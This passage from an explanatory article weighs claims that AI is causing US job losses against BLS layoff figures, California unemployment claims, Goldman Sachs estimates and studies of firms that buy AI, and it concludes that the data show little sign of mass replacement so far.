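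New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require employers and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, according to Giella.

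All of these measures rely on the employer's account of why it cut jobs. The automation displacement bill would make that account easiest to check, because employers would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI supplier. But the accounts firm could truthfully report its invoice software and the hours it saves, and a reader would still need the firm's order book to learn that the third clerk's job would have been cut anyway.

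## Comparing the claims with employment data

Unlike most of the checks so far, employment data don't depend on what an employer chose to disclose. Government surveys, benefit claims and payroll records show how many people lost or found work, whether or not anyone mentioned AI.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | What should happen in the occupations most exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Layoffs and unemployment rise faster than in other occupations |
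| AI automates tasks and firms redraw the jobs | People do different tasks and hiring may slow, but layoffs rise only where employers can pool the hours saved |
| Firms relabel ordinary layoffs | Nothing unusual, since sales and interest rates affect exposed and unexposed occupations alike |
| Payroll money moves to AI spending | Nothing unusual, since the cuts come at the companies that spend most on AI, whatever the occupation |

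In practice these predictions overlap. Technology companies employ many programmers, who are highly exposed to AI, so a slump in that industry would make exposed occupations look worse even if AI did none of their work. The first two readings are also hard to tell apart in employment data, because an engineer who loses her job counts as unemployed whether AI does all her work or helps two colleagues cover it. The data are more useful for testing whether AI is causing job losses on a large scale.

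### April's AI cuts and all US layoffs

Challenger's 21,490 AI-attributed cuts are few compared with the number of Americans who lose jobs in an ordinary month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put layoffs and discharges in April at 1,549,000, or 1,692,000 after seasonal adjustment. Challenger doesn't seasonally adjust its figures, so the unadjusted number is the better comparison. The AI-attributed cuts equal about 1.4% of that number, and all 83,387 announced cuts equal about 5.4%.

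The two sources measure different things, so 1.4% isn't the share of layoffs that AI caused. The bureau surveys about 21,000 workplaces and estimates how many people employers removed from their payrolls during the month. Its total includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs ended, but it counts resignations and retirements separately. Challenger counts job cuts when employers announce them. Someone Procter & Gamble dismisses in 2029 will belong in the bureau's figures for that year, but Challenger may have counted her job in November 2026. The bureau's estimate also covers small layoffs that nobody announces, like the accounts clerk's.

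The official figures are also too imprecise to show a change of this size. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its April estimates, it raised its March figure for layoffs by 17,000, nearly four-fifths of April's AI-attributed cuts. In May, announced cuts attributed to AI rose to 38,579, while the bureau reported 1.7 million layoffs, the same as in April. Because the bureau's total is rounded to the nearest 100,000, it could hide the whole increase even if everyone affected had left in May.

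Ed Yardeni relied on this survey for his evidence of AI-related job losses, the 150,000 extra layoffs in professional and business services in March. The bureau has since published April's figures, shown here in thousands after seasonal adjustment:

| Industry | April 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 480 | 561 | 449 |
| Information | 39 | 60 | 60 |
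| Finance and insurance | 61 | 26 | 31 |
| All industries | 1,818 | 1,884 | 1,692 |

Layoffs in professional and business services fell by 112,000 in April, leaving them 31,000 lower than a year earlier, so March looks more like a one-month spike than the start of a trend. The sector includes temporary staffing agencies, cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers and consultants, so a spike there may have nothing to do with office work.

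The information industry, which includes software publishers, would have been a better example for Yardeni. Its layoffs rose by more than half in a year and stayed high in April. But technology companies cutting jobs to pay for AI would produce the same increase. Finance and insurance also employ many people in exposed occupations, but their layoffs fell by half over the same period, which would be strange if AI were replacing office workers generally.

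### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Industry figures mix workers exposed to AI with those who aren't, so several groups of researchers have compared occupations instead. The Yale Budget Lab tracked how American workers are distributed among occupations. The lab's researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations at greatest risk should be employing fewer people. They looked at the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found a broadly stable labour market.

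The lab has repeated the analysis with newer data and looked at how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed. According to Fortune (2026), it reported that the picture still "largely reflects stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

Comparing the claims with employment data is a reasonable test of job replacement but a poor test of task automation, because an accounts clerk who no longer enters invoices is still counted as an accounts clerk. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), published in July, looked at the activities within jobs and found changes that didn't come from shifts in the mix of jobs. Task automation should produce this kind of change. Revelio also found that demand for the most exposed roles had fallen since October 2022 relative to the least exposed.

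In March 2026, Anthropic published a study that measured exposure to AI partly by which tasks people gave to its Claude models. The study found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The monthly rate at which young people found jobs in those occupations fell by about half a percentage point, while the rate for less exposed occupations stayed at around 2%, according to TechInformed.

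That works out to an average drop of 14% from 2022, which is unrelated to the 14% that Hampole and colleagues found in their study of AI within companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the hiring result was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

The newer *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland on 9 November, reached a different conclusion about unemployment. It found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving their jobs any faster.

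Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs if people take longer to find work. If 100 people in an occupation lose their jobs each month and each takes three months to find another, about 300 are unemployed at any time. If the search takes four months, the number rises to about 400, but layoff announcements would not show the increase.

Kaymak's result fits the Stanford payroll study, which also traced the problem to slower hiring rather than departures. The result counts against the idea that employers are dismissing exposed workers in unusually large numbers. But it doesn't establish that AI slowed hiring, since earlier overhiring could have the same effect.

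Older workers may be having trouble too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest.

### Benefit claims in California

California has some of the most detailed evidence on layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts unemployment claims by the AI exposure of the occupation each claimant selected, then compares claims before and after ChatGPT's release. High-exposure occupations, such as software development and customer service, accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025. The increase was not statistically significant, and the paper found no statewide surge through May 2026.

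Among exposed workers, claims did rise for university graduates, people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and people in technology-related industries, and they were still high in May 2026. Hyman and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to AI alone because technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring, although that explanation is less convincing for claims made in 2025 and 2026.

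The researchers also checked what happened after major layoffs that companies had plausibly linked to AI. Unemployment claims from high-exposure occupations spiked, so a large layoff of exposed workers does show up in the data. But the spikes don't show that AI caused the layoffs. A technology company that blamed AI for an ordinary layoff would produce the same spike, because many of the people it dismissed would be programmers.

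The statewide figures haven't worsened since. The October update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put the three-month average of new claims from high-exposure occupations at about 49,800 a month, down slightly from 50,500 in September.

### Goldman Sachs's two estimates

Economists at Goldman Sachs have tried to estimate AI's total effect on employment, including jobs that employers never filled. Two of their estimates are in circulation: losses of about 16,000 and about 11,000 jobs a month.

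Elsie Peng published the first in April 2026. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains that she combined a score for the risk that AI displaces workers in an occupation with an index of how well AI can assist them. For example, customer service agents and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but AI is more likely to assist designers than replace them because they visit sites and do less structured work.

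Peng estimated that over the previous year AI eliminated roughly 25,000 jobs a month by substituting for workers and added about 9,000 a month by making others more productive, according to Fortune (2026). The difference of 16,000 is a reduction in monthly payroll growth rather than a count of layoffs. If employers would have added 60,000 jobs in a month without AI but add only 44,000 with it, payroll growth is 16,000 lower even if nobody is laid off.

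Over a year, the drag adds up to 192,000 jobs, a little over 0.1% of US employment. That is consistent with Peng's estimate that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. She thought the real effect was probably smaller, because her method doesn't fully capture hiring to build data centres or the extra demand from AI-related income gains.

The meaning of the 11,000 figure is less clear. It comes from the bank's AI Adoption Tracker, which Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs published in late May. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) said the figure had improved because data-centre construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. That would make it a net figure that includes construction. But the article's picture caption refers to jobs lost "in AI-affected industries", which wouldn't normally include construction. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*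 (Lichtenberg, 2026) used the same description in December.

Subtracting 9,000 construction jobs from 16,000 leaves 7,000, not 11,000, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the question. The construction jobs are separate from the 9,000 jobs that Peng credited to AI assisting workers. The two estimates may therefore cover different things, and the fall from 16,000 to 11,000 isn't good evidence that AI's effect on office jobs shrank. According to the Miami Herald, Briggs has also given a range of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, concentrated in technology, management consulting and graphic design.

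All of these figures are modelled and can't be read directly from the official payroll numbers. On 4 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. That revision is several times Goldman's estimated monthly drag.

Goldman's latest tracker, published in December, contains some evidence that AI is hurting employment. Outside manufacturing, industries that used more AI had weaker payroll growth, and higher AI use went with higher unemployment. The bank called the relationship statistically significant. Overhiring could also explain this pattern if it was worst in the industries that adopted AI first. In August the bank's economists described the effects on hiring as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing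 Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

The tracker also counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Like Challenger's count, this total depends on companies naming AI as the reason, so it doesn't independently confirm that AI caused the layoffs.

### Companies that buy AI

Exposure scores are limited because they vary by occupation and not by employer. Two accounting firms with identical staff get the same score even if only one uses AI. Different measures also give the same occupation different scores. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites a comparison of seven measures in which computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. The paper also notes that Anthropic found meaningful use of AI in only 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory do 94%.

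Kharazian and colleagues looked at which companies paid for AI instead of using exposure scores. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, and Simon works for Revelio Labs. They matched Ramp's spending records with Revelio's employment histories for 21,559 US firms between January 2021 and February 2026. The employment histories come from online professional profiles.

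The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They put the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in a high-intensity group and the rest in a low-intensity group. They then compared each adopter with firms in the same group that would adopt AI later but hadn't yet. Firms that never bought AI would have been a misleading comparison because they were already growing more slowly.

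Over the two years after adoption, high-intensity adopters had 10.2% more staff than the comparison implied they would have had without adopting. Their entry-level headcount was 12% higher, and they added engineers and customer service staff, two groups considered at risk from AI. Low-intensity adopters showed no significant change.

AI probably did not cause all of this growth. High-intensity adopters had only 27 employees on average, and the typical one had grown by 8.9% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. In three of the 11 pre-adoption months the researchers checked, headcount in the high-intensity group already differed significantly from headcount in the comparison firms.

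The effect is also suspiciously large. After 18 months the gap was about 32%, which is eight or nine extra people at a firm of 27. At the start, such a firm was spending about $900 a month on AI. AI may well have helped some of these firms grow, but it seems at least as likely that fast-growing start-ups buy more of it. A growing firm may also take customers from rivals that then cut jobs, in which case total employment doesn't rise.

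The result for low-intensity adopters may be more relevant to the layoff debate. These firms were larger, averaging 193 employees, and showed no signs of unusual growth in total headcount before adoption. They spent only about $3 per employee each month on AI at first, and their headcount hardly changed. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian advises readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI. His study is a good reason to doubt that buying AI usually leads to layoffs, but it can't show whether Oracle or Cloudflare told the truth.

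Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) similarly reported that small businesses using AI grew their headcount about 7% more in the first year than those that didn't, based on data from the payroll company Gusto. The difference may partly reflect which businesses choose to adopt AI.

Hyman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which used Danish administrative records and found that firms adopting AI didn't significantly change their employment patterns. This agrees with the French finding on total employment. Strict employment law might explain the absence of layoffs in France, but is a less likely explanation in Denmark, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily.

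AI may affect employment differently at large companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that they expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add more technical jobs. If these expectations prove correct, a study of mostly small firms will miss many of the cuts.

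### How real displacement could stay hidden

Even severe job losses in a small occupation might not show up in national statistics. The most exposed quarter of US jobs covers about 40 million people. If one occupation in that group employs 100,000 people and AI eliminates 20,000 of their jobs, a fifth of those workers are out of work, but the group's unemployment rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

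State data have the same problem. If a quarter of the 21,490 jobs had belonged to people in exposed occupations in California, and all of them had claimed benefits in the same month, the roughly 5,400 extra claims would have raised the three-month average by only about 1,800, or 3.6%. The unadjusted average moved by more than that in September, when it fell by 4.4%.

Displacement can also happen without layoffs. If the accounts firm buys invoice software and doesn't replace a clerk who retires, nobody at the firm loses a job. The person who would have been hired might find another job, perhaps a worse one. She would count as unemployed only if she had no work and was actively looking for it.

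*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the measure included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

But a Census Bureau working paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees were five percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because some moved into lower-paying industries. The two findings are compatible. Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment among recent graduates in general, so a computer science graduate who took a lower-paid job in a shop wouldn't be counted as unemployed. The Census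 Bureau's paper looked at the most exposed degrees and also measured pay.

The effects may also take time to appear. By December, only 25% of US workplaces used AI, according to Goldman's tracker, and many had only just started. Most of the studies above end before AI improved greatly in the autumn of 2026. Employers may also be waiting for a downturn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Briggs found companies historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a recession could trigger layoffs that companies have put off for years.

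### Why finding no effect still matters

A study that finds no effect can still rule out effects large enough for it to detect. If AI had eliminated 1% of US jobs through layoffs over the past year, more than 1.5 million jobs would have been lost. Spread evenly, that is at least 125,000 extra layoffs a month, enough to raise the official monthly total by more than 7%. In April 2026, the official total was 126,000 lower than a year earlier.

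Layoffs for other reasons might have fallen enough to hide an increase in AI layoffs. But then people in occupations exposed to AI should have been losing their jobs at a higher rate than everyone else, and Kaymak found that they weren't. California's statewide unemployment claims should also have shifted more towards those occupations than they did.

An AI-driven slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out, because several studies found signs of one. But if employers had stopped filling millions of jobs because of AI, the people who would have taken them would now be unemployed, outside the labour force or in other occupations. In that case, the Yale researchers would probably have seen a much larger change in the occupational mix.

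A possible delay is a good reason to keep checking, but it isn't evidence that mass replacement has already happened. The strongest objection to the null results is that many of the studies depend on similar exposure scores, so an error in those scores could affect several studies at once. The official layoff totals and Ramp's spending records are less open to this objection because they don't use exposure scores.

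These results are evidence against reading the April report as a sign of mass replacement, but they can't show what happened to the 21,490 jobs. The national figures would look much the same whether AI had completely taken over all of those jobs or employers had made every cut for other reasons and attributed them to AI.
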